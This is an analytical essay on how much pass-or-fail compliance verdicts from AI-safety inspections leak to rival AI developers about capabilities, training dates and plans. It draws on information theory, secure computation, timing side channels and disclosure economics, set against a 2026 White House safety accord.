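# How much a compliance verdict leaks about an AI developer's capabilities and plans

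## What a compliance verdict is and what rivals could learn from it

A compliance verdict is an inspector's statement that an AI developer has or has not kept a stated commitment, such as testing each new model for dangerous knowledge of biology before releasing it, or keeping the training of a model below an agreed size. The inspector sees the developer's confidential information but reports only the verdict to the other developers, so competitors could check each other's promises without reading each other's files.

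A rival that hears "pass" learns that the developer kept its promise. It may also learn about what the promise covered, such as a model of a certain strength or a training run on a certain date. For example, if an inspector announces that a company has passed the test it must take before releasing a new model, rivals can guess that a new model is about to appear. A leak is any such change in a rival's beliefs about something the developer wanted to keep secret. It can happen even when the inspector is honest, the computers are secure and the report is one word long.

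### Why developers want proof but keep their files closed

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, said publicly that development needed to slow down. In theory each company could have slowed its own work at any time. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives several reasons why they sought a joint arrangement instead. Competition had produced part of the progress, the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large stock market listings, though OpenAI had postponed its listing for the year.

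A company that spends three months on safety tests while its competitor spends none falls three months behind. Its tests may also do little to protect the public, since the competitor releases its untested model anyway. Baker, Kulp and colleagues make this argument about states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Their example is an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its builders were careless about security. If one state is careless, another's precautions do little good and can leave the careful state at a strategic disadvantage. States may therefore refuse to limit themselves unless they can verify that others do the same.

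Only some of this carries over to companies. American developers share a government and a court system, which rival powers lack, and they may not need methods that work even against a state determined to hide a violation, the standard Baker and colleagues set. But Baker and colleagues also apply the case for verification to domestic regulation, and they cite reports that leading AI companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety or rushed out products. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a more recent New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A competitor cannot see from outside whether a developer is ignoring such concerns.

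Developers will not open their records to each other, though that would be the obvious remedy, and their reasons have little to do with bad faith. A frontier model is a file of numbers, and whoever copies the file has the product. The training data and code would show rivals how the developer made the model, including which expensive ideas worked. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who compare their plans can get into legal trouble. Altman's remark that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety makes sense only given that risk.

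This is the reason for using an intermediary. Amodei has proposed that frontier companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, ABC News reports, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Evaluators with that much access could see nearly everything a rival would like to know, so what a rival learns depends on what the evaluators report and to whom.

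### The White House accord of September 2026

The question became practical on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

The accord runs to two pages and contains four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees all of this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems in them. The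 companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a mechanism for enforcing it.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments with deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth commitment is softer, because the companies only "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem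 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company's own directors read what its auditors find. Neither Mascellino nor the Associated Press reporters Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, mention any step at which one company's findings reach another company, the government or the public. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but Rugaber and colleagues do not report what those people would receive. The signatories' regular meetings concern standards, and a company could presumably choose how much to say there about its own audit.

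The accord provides for inspectors and, in the January reviews, for something close to a compliance verdict, but it does not provide for telling rivals the results. If nothing changes, a competitor will be able to observe that a company has hired an auditor and published a roadmap, which is weak evidence that the company's controls work. A signatory could go further and announce that its board had found it in compliance. Its rivals would then know that it had passed, but not which requirements the verdict covered.

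Critics have already raised that last difficulty. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, which would profit from stricter auditor qualifications. Even so, two developers could fulfil the same commitment through audits of very different rigour, so a "pass" in one would mean much less than a "pass" in the other.

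### Binary, graded and delayed reports

Suppose the developers did agree to inform each other, and suppose the rule, an example from Baker and colleagues, was that a model must score below some level Y on a test of a specific risk. Y is then the threshold at which the verdict changes.

A binary report on this rule has two possible values, pass or fail. A graded report has more than two, and might give the model's score or a band such as "well below the limit" or "close to the limit". A delayed report comes out a fixed or random time after the period it describes, so rivals might learn in July how the developer stood in January. It can contain anything from a single pass or fail to a full table of scores.

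Baker and colleagues propose compliance tests that output only yes or no. They acknowledge that more output would make the result clearer but would also leak more information.

A bare "fail" could mean that someone missed a filing date or that the developer has a hidden data centre, and rivals who cannot tell which may abandon the agreement over a clerical slip. Rivals also cannot tell from a bare "pass" whether a model is just under the limit or far below it. Desai thinks a report should state its scope (which commitments and models the auditor checked, and what the auditor left out), its limitations and its material findings, because a reader who lacks these may mistake a narrow result for a general endorsement.

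That advice is sound from the point of view of a customer or regulator, but following it also helps competitors. A list of the safeguards an auditor examined can reveal some of what the developer is building, and a note that one model fell outside the scope confirms that the model exists. Desai is writing about trust in auditors and Baker and colleagues about secrets between hostile states, so they do not directly contradict each other, but rival AI developers face both problems.

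In practice, a binary report has a third possible outcome, which is no report. If an inspected party refuses to cooperate, Baker and colleagues suggest that the others could presume a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. A developer that worries about what a verdict would reveal therefore cannot avoid the problem by refusing to cooperate, because the refusal will also change what its rivals believe, probably in a way it dislikes.

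### What a rival could do with what it learns

Baker and colleagues want verification to protect models, data and code. A verdict hands over none of these files, but it can reveal facts about them. The table lists the main facts a developer would want to protect, a commitment whose verdict might reveal something about each fact, and how a rival could use it.

| Protected fact | A commitment that touches it | What a rival could do |
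|---|---|---|
| Capability level: how strong the best internal model is, released or not | No model scores above a set level on a risk test | Speed up if it finds itself behind |
| Pace of progress | A limit on how fast capabilities may rise | Speed up, or defect if keeping to the limit means never catching up |
| Training dates | An inspection before each large training run | Bring its own run forward, or release a model before the new one is ready |
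| Compute: how much computing power the developer uses | No training run above a set number of operations | Buy chips to match, or work out how large a secret run would need to be to win |
| Research direction | A ban or a special safeguard on one technique | Copy the direction and skip the dead ends |
| Release plans | Safety tests before each release | Time a launch or a price cut to spoil the developer's own |

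People in the industry have already discussed similar commitments. Amodei wants the leading companies to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". If an inspector certified that a company had kept within such a limit, competitors would learn an upper bound on its pace. On the day of the White House signing, Altman told a television interviewer that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". If that kind of pacing became a commitment, a verdict on it would almost by definition concern OpenAI's training schedule. The day before the interview, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which also revealed that it had a model ready to roll out.

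The facts in the table lose their value to a rival at different rates. A release date is useful only until the release. Capability levels also become outdated quickly at the present rate of progress. Knowledge that a line of research works can stay useful for much longer, because the rival can build on it. A six-month delay would therefore remove most of the value of some leaks but little of the value of others.

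Most of the uses in the table are ordinary competition, unwelcome to the developer but harmless to the agreement. Defection, which means secretly breaking a commitment while others keep it, is more serious because the verdict exists to prevent it. A leak could make a rival more or less likely to defect. A company that discovers it is far behind may decide that keeping its promises means losing. One that discovers it is only slightly behind may think a short secret effort would be enough to overtake the leader. But a company that learns the competitor it feared is behind has less reason to defect.

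A leak through the verdict differs from theft of what the intermediary holds. An evaluator with a badge and a company laptop is a target for hackers and could be bribed. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could itself compromise sensitive information, and they recommend technical protections and thorough vetting of any monitoring device. Such security reduces theft but not the leak, because the rival learns from a report that everyone agreed to publish. Developers can reduce the leak only by changing what the report contains, when it comes out or what it covers.

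The size of a leak also depends on the rival's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned to the protected fact before the report arrived. Competitors watch each other's chip purchases, job advertisements and product launches, and a verdict that confirms what they had already worked out changes their estimates little. Information theorists measure the change in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a much stronger model in training. It then hears that the developer has passed an inspection that companies request mainly before large training runs, and it raises its estimate to 90%, even though the inspector never mentioned a new model.

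## Theory: what a single pass or fail reveals

A rival that raises its estimate of the probability of a hidden training run from 50% to 90% has lost about half a bit of uncertainty. That figure comes from a formula in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). To work out how much information a telegraph or telephone line could carry, Shannon needed to measure how uncertain the receiver is before a message arrives. The same measure applies to a rival waiting for a verdict.

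### Entropy, mutual information and surprise

Suppose a rival assigns a probability p(c) to each possible value c of a protected fact C, such as a developer's capability level. The entropy of C, in bits, is

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where the sum runs over all the possible values. Entropy is zero when the rival is certain. It is highest when all the values are equally likely, so eight equally likely levels give log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For a yes-or-no question it is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%.

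Shannon showed that only this formula, apart from the choice of unit, meets three reasonable requirements. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely possibilities, and give the same total if someone splits one choice into two successive steps. He put little weight on this proof, though, and thought the measure's real justification would come from its uses.

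When the verdict V arrives, the rival's probabilities change and so does the entropy. The average entropy that remains, weighting each verdict by its chance, is the conditional entropy H(C|V). The average leak is the difference, which information theorists call the mutual information:

I(C;V) = H(C) − H(C|V)

Swapping C and V gives the same number, so I(C;V) is also H(V) − H(V|C), which is often easier to calculate.

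Averages can hide a rare outcome that matters a lot. The information in one outcome v is

h(v) = −log₂ p(v)

Lecture slides from the University of Liège illustrate how less likely outcomes carry more information, using a game in which the player hunts for a submarine in a grid of 64 squares. The first guess has a 1 in 64 chance of hitting. A hit carries 6 bits of information, while a miss carries only 0.02. Likewise, if a rival thinks a developer has a 99% chance of passing a compliance check, a pass carries 0.01 bits and a fail carries 6.6. The verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always a pass.

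A surprising verdict can leave the rival more uncertain than before. Suppose the rival is 98% sure that a developer is at level 5 and gives levels 7 and 8 a 1% chance each. If the developer then fails a check that requires it to be at level 6 or below, the fail carries 5.6 bits of information. But the rival now considers levels 7 and 8 equally likely, so its entropy rises from 0.16 bits to 1. Shannon's result that learning one thing never increases uncertainty about another holds only on average. Mutual information alone can therefore understate the effect of a single surprising fail.

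### A ceiling on an eight-level scale

Suppose a developer has promised to stay at level 6 or below, and a rival thinks all eight levels are equally likely. A pass, which has a 75% chance, rules out levels 7 and 8 and gives the rival 0.415 bits of information. A fail has a 25% chance and gives the rival 2 bits, because only levels 7 and 8 remain possible. The average leak is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits, a little over a quarter of the rival's initial 3 bits of uncertainty.

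Moving the ceiling changes these numbers:

| Highest permitted level | Chance of a pass | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average leak in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0 | cannot happen | 0 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 0.19 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 75% | 0.42 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 0.68 | 1.42 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 1.42 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

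A verdict leaks the most on average when the rival thinks the developer is equally likely to pass or fail. A lax ceiling leaks less on average, but it also restrains the developer less, and with a ceiling of 7 the rare fail reveals the developer's exact level. With a strict ceiling, a pass reveals more than a fail. If the ceiling is 1, a pass shows that the developer is at the bottom of the scale.

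The table keeps the rival's beliefs fixed as the ceiling changes, which is not very realistic. A developer that signs up to a ceiling of 2 presumably expects to keep to it, and rivals will treat the signature as evidence. By the time the verdict arrives, they may put the chance of a pass at 99%, in which case the verdict leaks only 0.08 bits. They will already have learned roughly how strong the developer is from its decision to sign.

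An intermediary may also report the wrong verdict, by mistake or on purpose. If it is wrong 10% of the time, it reports a pass with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The entropy of the verdict is then 0.88 bits, but 0.47 of those bits come from the intermediary's errors. The remaining 0.41 bits are the leak, about half the leak from an error-free verdict. However, one in four reported fails now falls on a developer that complied, and a developer that broke its promise passes one time in ten. The leak reaches zero only if the intermediary is wrong half the time, when its verdict is no better than a coin toss at showing whether the developer complied.

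### When a verdict leaks nothing

Shannon's work also implies that a verdict leaks nothing about a developer's capability level if and only if the two are statistically independent. This means that the rival's probability for every level is the same after the verdict as before it. Perfect secrecy in cryptography requires the same condition. Lecture notes from Boston University define it as the case where seeing the encrypted message does not change the probability of any original message.

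A useful verdict on a capability limit cannot meet this condition, so a developer cannot prove that it is below the limit and keep its capability entirely secret. In the eight-level example, a pass lowers the chance that the developer is at level 8 from one in eight to zero. A verdict on any limit also changes the odds, as long as capability affects the verdict and the rival does not already know the result. If the rival already knows the result, or if the verdict does not depend on capability, nothing leaks, but the rival also learns nothing about whether the developer kept to the limit.

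For other commitments, the verdict is much closer to being independent of capability. Suppose developers promise to employ a safety team, and 95% of those in the upper half of the capability scale keep the promise, compared with 90% of those in the lower half. A pass then raises the chance that a developer is in the upper half from 50% to 51%. On average, the verdict leaks 0.007 bits about which half the developer is in, less than a hundredth of the leak from the ceiling at level 6. The verdict has an entropy of 0.38 bits, but nearly all of what the rival learns from it is about the safety team.

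The commitments that leak least about capability also tend to do least to limit it. A company that promises to employ a safety team, for example, can keep that promise and still train whatever it likes. A verdict that leaks nothing about one protected fact may also leak a lot about another. Suppose a developer promises to devote at least a fifth of its computing power to safety research. The verdict may reveal very little about how strong its models are, but if rivals know how much computing power the safety researchers use, they can infer from a pass that the company's total is at most five times as much.

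### Why bits are not harm

The number of bits a rival learns does not measure how useful the information is to it. If an intermediary's certificate accidentally includes the code name of the developer's next model, and the rival had thought 1,024 names equally likely, the rival learns 10 bits but has no use for them.

Suppose the same rival is considering a secret training run, which would break the agreement. The run would overtake the developer only if the developer is at level 4 or below, and the rival thinks the chance of that is 50%. If overtaking is worth 1 to the rival, a failed attempt 0 and keeping the agreement 0.6, then defecting has an expected value of 0.5, so the rival keeps the agreement. The developer then passes a check with a ceiling of 4. From that one bit, the rival learns that the secret run would succeed, so it defects.

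Computer scientists faced a related problem in measuring how much a program reveals about a password or key. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, works through an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which two programs handle a secret number 64 binary digits long. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine digits. Measured by mutual information, the second program leaks slightly more, 9 bits compared with 8.2. But the first gives an attacker the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 digits unknown.

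Smith's alternative measures the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before the verdict, this is the probability of the likeliest value. After the verdict it is the same thing, averaged over the possible verdicts. Minus log₂ of the chance is called the min-entropy, and the leak is

log₂ (chance of a correct guess after the verdict ÷ chance before it)

By this measure the program that sometimes prints everything leaks 61 bits and the other leaks 9.

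In the eight-level example, the rival's chance of naming the developer's exact level is one in eight before the verdict. It is one in six after a pass and one in two after a fail, which averages to one in four when weighted by the probability of each verdict. The chance has doubled, so the min-entropy leak is 1 bit. The leak is the same for every ceiling from 1 to 7, so moving the ceiling does not help against a rival that wants the exact level. Blurring also helps little, since an error rate of 10% halves the mutual information but lowers the min-entropy leak only to 0.85 bits.

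Most rivals don't need to know the exact capability level. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the analyst specify what the attacker wants. A gain function g(w, c) gives the value to the attacker, between 0 and 1, of choosing action w when the secret is c. The attacker picks the action with the highest expected gain, and the leak is log₂ of the ratio of that gain with the verdict to that gain without it. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only an exact guess has any value.

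The rival with the secret training run can expect a gain of at most 0.6 without the verdict. With it, the rival gets 1 after a pass and 0.6 after a fail, or 0.8 on average, so the gain-based leak is log₂ (0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 0.42 bits. The leak is zero for the code name because the verdict doesn't change the rival's best action or its gain.

The amount leaked can depend heavily on the attacker's goal. In *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013) describe a database of 1,000 users, each with a 10-bit password, and a program that reveals one random user's password. If the attacker wants the whole database, the program leaks 10 bits out of 10,000. If the attacker wants one particular user's password, it leaks about 1 bit out of 10. If any user's password will do, it leaks all 10 bits. A developer's competitor is often in that last position, because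 almost any weakness or plan it discovers will be of some use.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues showed that the harm from a single verdict is limited, whatever the rival wants and whatever it believed beforehand. The gain-based leak can never exceed the largest possible min-entropy leak. For a report with two values this is 1 bit, so one verdict can at most double the rival's expected gain. This is because even without the verdict, the rival could toss a coin, treat heads as a pass and tails as a fail, and act accordingly. Half the time the coin would match the real verdict, and the rival would do as well as if it had seen it. The bound assumes that no outcome is worth less than zero to the rival, so it is less informative about a rival that a wrong move could ruin. Repeated verdicts can also reveal far more than one.

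Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also explain that one report is safer than another against every possible rival when someone could produce it from the other without any further information about the secret. An intermediary that turns a test score into a pass or a fail therefore never leaks more than it would by publishing the score. McIver and others later proved that no other kind of report has this guarantee. Neither of two different ceilings is safer than the other against every rival. A rival trying to tell level 6 from level 7 gets its answer from a ceiling of 6 and learns nothing from a ceiling of 4, while the reverse is true for a rival trying to tell level 4 from level 5.

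### What cryptography can and cannot hide

Cryptography can keep a developer's model, data and code secret during a compliance check, but if the result depends on the developer's capabilities, it still reveals something about them. Supporters of verification often make the broader claim that cryptography removes the conflict between proof and secrecy. Harack (2026), for example, writes in *AI Verification* that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty "without having to spill their secrets", because each side would see only the result of an agreed computation.

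One of the main techniques is secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate something from their private data without showing the data to each other. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) describes a simple version for adding numbers. Suppose four developers want to know their combined computing power. The first adds a secret random number to its own figure and passes the sum to the second. Each of the others adds its figure and passes the new sum on, until the last returns the total to the first, which subtracts the random number and announces the result. The arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so each running total looks random to whoever receives it.

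In this version, the second and fourth developers can work out the third developer's figure by comparing the sums they sent and received. Lindell and Pinkas describe a similar flaw in a protocol that checks whether two numbers are equal by comparing them digit by digit and stopping at the first difference. The stopping point shows how many leading digits agree. Cryptographers can repair flaws like these. They judge a protocol against an imaginary world in which everyone gives their data to a perfectly honest outsider, who does the calculation and hands back only the result. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm than in that world.

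The honest outsider is an ideal version of the intermediary that AI developers would use. Cryptography at its best can therefore replace the intermediary, but rivals will learn exactly as much from the result as they would from an honest intermediary's verdict. Lindell and Pinkas point out that if two people securely compute their average salary, each can work out the other's salary exactly. In an auction that reveals only the winning bid, everyone learns that the other bids were lower. Similarly, when a developer passes a check on a capability ceiling, everyone learns that it is at level 6 or below. Lindell and Pinkas stress that their field covers how to compute something securely and leaves open whether it should be computed at all.

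A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that its model scored below a limit on an agreed test, while keeping the model, its answers and the score secret. Formally, the person checking the proof must be able to produce everything they see on their own, knowing only that the statement is true. The proof therefore still reveals that the statement is true, and here the statement is about the model's capability. A developer whose model is over the limit cannot produce a valid proof, and its rivals will probably take the missing proof as a fail.

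Neither technique guarantees that the developer entered the right data. Even the honest outsider in the imaginary world has to use whatever data the participants provide, and a developer could submit a weaker model than its best one. Hardware also cannot hide what a result implies. An inspection device that shows only "valid" or "invalid", like one Sandia National Laboratories simulated, can protect the measurements behind the result, but observers can still draw conclusions from the result itself.

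*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) examines what a computation's output reveals about the private inputs, a leak that cryptography doesn't prevent. It defines a general measure of this leak, with Shannon's entropy, min-entropy and the gain-based measure as special cases, and studies how much accuracy the participants must give up for more privacy. The intermediary that is wrong 10% of the time is a crude example of that trade-off.

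### What rivals already know

The information a verdict leaks may not matter much, because AI developers already watch each other closely. If a rival is already 95% sure that a developer is at level 6 or below, the average leak falls from 0.81 bits to 0.29, and a pass leaks only 0.07 bits.

But knowing more in advance can make the verdict more revealing. Suppose rumours have narrowed the developer's level to 6 or 7, with equal chances. A verdict on the ceiling at level 6 then reveals which it is and leaks a full bit, more than the 0.81 bits it leaked to the rival that had heard nothing. The best-informed rivals may therefore learn the most if the developer is close to the limit, and a limit on frontier models is likely to be close to the developer's level.

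Rumours can also be wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a version of the min-entropy measure for attackers whose outside information, such as posts on social networks, may be inaccurate, misleading or out of date. A developer may benefit from a rumour that its models are weaker or stronger than they are. If a rival is 95% sure that a developer is under the ceiling, a fail gives the rival 4.3 bits and corrects a belief that may have suited the developer.

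The objection also weakens the case for verdicts on capability limits. Rivals who can tell from hiring and rumour that a developer is under the ceiling would hardly need an intermediary to check, and the verdict will leak information to any who can't. But rivals who are privately sure may still want an official verdict to cite in a dispute or show to a regulator, and it would leak almost nothing to them.

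## Theory: what repeated checks, timing, thresholds and scope reveal

A single pass or fail leaks at most one bit on average, but an agreement that lasts for years produces many verdicts. Rivals also see when the inspector comes, what the inspector tests for and which developers the agreement covers. A developer that worries only about the wording of the verdict can reveal more through these details than through the verdict.

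### Repeated checks

Suppose an inspector checks a developer every month for a year against the same capability ceiling. A developer whose capability only rises can never pass again once it has failed. Either it passes all twelve checks or it first fails in one of the twelve months, so there are 13 possible histories, and the year's verdicts leak at most log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. If passes and fails could come in any order, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences, and the verdicts could leak up to 12 bits.

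The leak is that large only if the rival thinks all 13 histories are equally likely. If the rival expects a 5% chance each month that the developer will cross the ceiling, the average leak over the year is 2.6 bits. A full year of passes has a 54% chance and leaks 0.9 bits. A first fail in July has a chance of under 4% and leaks 4.8 bits, because it dates the crossing to within a month. The date may be more useful to the rival than knowing that the developer crossed. If the rival crossed the same ceiling in January, it learns that it is about six months ahead.

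The limit of 13 histories depends on the measured quantity never falling. That is a fair assumption for the strength of a developer's best model, but not for the computing power the developer uses each month, which can fall. A year of verdicts on monthly computing power could take any of the 4,096 forms.

Checks reveal far more if someone can choose each ceiling after seeing the last answer. Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100. If the developer passes with a ceiling of 50, its score is in the lower half. If it then fails with a ceiling of 25, its score is between 25 and 50. Each further check at the midpoint halves the range again, so five checks narrow it to 1/32 of the scale, or about 3 points. Five evenly spaced ceilings that the developers fix in advance only divide the scale into six bands of about 17 points each.

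No developer would knowingly let a rival run this search, but it could happen gradually if the developers meet every quarter to revise their limits and one of them argues for a tighter ceiling each time the others pass. Separate agreements that set different limits on the same quantity would have a similar effect. As capability rises, old passes go out of date but old fails remain true, so the rival always keeps a lower bound on the developer's capability.

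The obvious defence is to fix the ceilings before the first check and cap the number of checks on any one quantity. But the developers then cannot quickly lower a ceiling when a new danger appears.

### When the inspector comes

An inspection that takes place only when a developer starts a large training run reveals the run, whatever the verdict. If a rival thinks there is a 10% chance in any month that a developer starts one, a month with an inspection gives the rival 3.3 bits of information and a month without one gives 0.15. The expected total over a year is 5.6 bits, which is more than twelve monthly verdicts on a capability ceiling could leak.

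An inspection on a fixed calendar leaks nothing about the date of the run, because the inspection happens whether or not there is a run. Between these two extremes, the inspector can announce inspections in batches or add dummy checks, which look the same from outside but don't correspond to a training run. The table shows how much each schedule leaks, assuming that runs start independently from month to month.

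| Schedule | Checks a year, on average | Leak a year about training dates, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only when a run starts, announced at once | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Only when a run starts, with one statement a quarter on whether any check took place | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| When a run starts, plus a dummy check in 30% of the other months | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Every month | 12 | 0 |

With the dummy checks, a rival that sees an inspection puts the chance of a new run at 27% instead of 100%. But the rival still knows that no run happened in months without an inspection, so some of the leak remains.

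Dates can carry information even when the messages are empty. Anantharam and Verdu (1994), in *Bits through queues*, looked at a line that delivers a fixed number of bits per second and found that it can carry more information than that number suggests, because the sender can also encode information in when the bits arrive. In the fuller version of the work, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) analysed a queue that serves one customer at a time. The sender chooses when identical customers join the queue, and the receiver sees only when they leave. Random service times blur the message but can't erase it. Even with the distribution of service times that is worst for the sender, the queue can carry 1/e nats, or about 0.53 bits, per average service time. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.)

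An inspector who takes a month on average to examine a model acts as a queue of this kind. A developer that chose its submission dates as a code could send a watching rival about half a bit a month, even if it passed every inspection. That figure assumes a long series of submissions and a deliberate code, so it would matter mainly to a competition authority that suspected two developers of signalling to each other. Random delays would not fully solve the problem, because Sundaresan and Verdú found in *Robust decoding for timing channels* that some information still gets through when the server deliberately adds time to jam the signal.

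A developer that wants to keep its plans secret has more to fear from accidental leaks through timing than from hidden messages sent on purpose. Computer scientists call the accidental kind a side channel and the deliberate kind a covert channel. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (2013) draws this distinction for users who share a scheduler, the part of a system that decides whose job it handles next. *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) gives the example of a home broadband router. An attacker sends the victim's connection a tiny request every hundredth of a second and times the replies. The replies slow down whenever the victim downloads something, and the pattern of delays can help identify the web page.

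AI developers who share an inspection team could be exposed in the same way. Suppose a company's routine filing normally takes a week but this time takes three. The inspectors are probably busy with something large, which could belong to only a few developers. The company learns this before any verdict and without reading a report about a competitor.

How much the timing of inspections reveals depends on the order in which inspectors take their cases. In *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers*, Gong and Kiyavash (2014) compared scheduling rules for a server shared by two users, one of them an attacker. If the server always works on the longer queue, the attacker learns exactly when each of the other user's jobs arrives. First come, first served also reveals every arrival time when the other user rarely submits jobs. In that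 situation, any server that follows a fixed rule and never sits idle while work is waiting leaks at least half of the arrival pattern. Reserving a fixed slot for each user leaks nothing, but the server then sits idle during one user's empty slots even if the other user is waiting.

Large training runs are rare, so AI developers would be in the situation where the leak is worst. But the attacker in this model can submit jobs as often as the server has room for them, while a developer that sent an inspector a new model every few days would attract attention. A rival that submits only a few filings a year would learn much less. Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam also studied a server that collects jobs from both users and handles them in separate batches. Larger batches improve privacy but lengthen the wait, which is a serious problem if a company cannot release a product until the inspector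 has finished.

The length of an inspection can also reveal whether the inspector found a problem. Suppose 10% of inspections uncover one. Of those, 80% run past two weeks, compared with 10% of the inspections that find nothing. When a developer's inspection enters its third week, a rival should raise its estimate of the chance of a problem from 10% to 47%. Even if the developer passes, the rival may still suspect that the developer was close to the limit or had to fix something first. Publishing every verdict on a date set in advance hides the length of the inspection, if the date is late enough for nearly every inspection to finish. An inspector who misses the date gives rivals the same clue as a long inspection.

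### What the inspector tests for and whom the agreement covers

Testing for an ability implies that someone thinks a model might have it. Suppose an inspector tests a developer's model for the ability to copy itself to other computers, and rivals think there is a 20% chance that the model shows signs of this ability. If inspectors run the test on 80% of the models that show such signs and on 20% of the others, learning about the test raises the rivals' estimate to 50%, even before there is a result.

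This leak goes away if every developer takes the same full set of tests every time, including tests that seem far-fetched for most of them. Running them all costs more, and a new test on the common list still reveals that somebody saw a reason to add it, but not who. If six developers are in the agreement, one that didn't ask for the test can only narrow the source to the other five.

Many proposed commitments require a developer to introduce safeguard Y if its model reaches capability X. Rivals can then learn about the model without a verdict, by watching for the safeguard. If a developer has promised to check customers' identities once a model can help design a dangerous virus, its first identity check suggests that the model can do so. Announcements of new safety levels leak information in the same way. A developer can weaken the signal by introducing the safeguard early, or on a fixed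 date regardless of what its models can do. But it then pays for protection it may not yet need, and its customers have to put up with the checks.

The list of participants can also reveal a company's capabilities or plans. If an agreement applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, every company on the list has done so. A company that joins late probably expects to pass, while one that leaves a month before an inspection probably either expects to fail or is planning something it would not want an inspector to see. Covering every developer from the start keeps the list from revealing who has exceeded the computing threshold, but a voluntary agreement cannot prevent companies from leaving.

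### Silence and refusal

A developer usually can't avoid all of this by saying nothing, according to a standard argument in economics known as unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently developed the argument for sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. Buyers assume that whatever a seller holds back is unfavourable.

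Suppose eight developers have between zero and seven unresolved safety problems, each with a different number, and an intermediary will certify the number for any developer that asks. At first, everyone assumes that a silent developer has the average number, 3.5. Developers with three problems or fewer disclose because it makes them look better than that. The silent developers now have between four and seven problems, with an average of 5.5, so those with four and five disclose too. The average rises to 6.5, and the developer with six discloses. Only the developer with seven is still silent, so everyone can infer its number.

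With a binary verdict, the argument takes a single step. If a developer could prove that it passed but doesn't, rivals conclude that it failed. This supports Baker and colleagues' suggestion that other parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

But unravelling requires strong assumptions. Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) list two of them. The audience must know that the sender always has the information, and disclosure must cost nothing.

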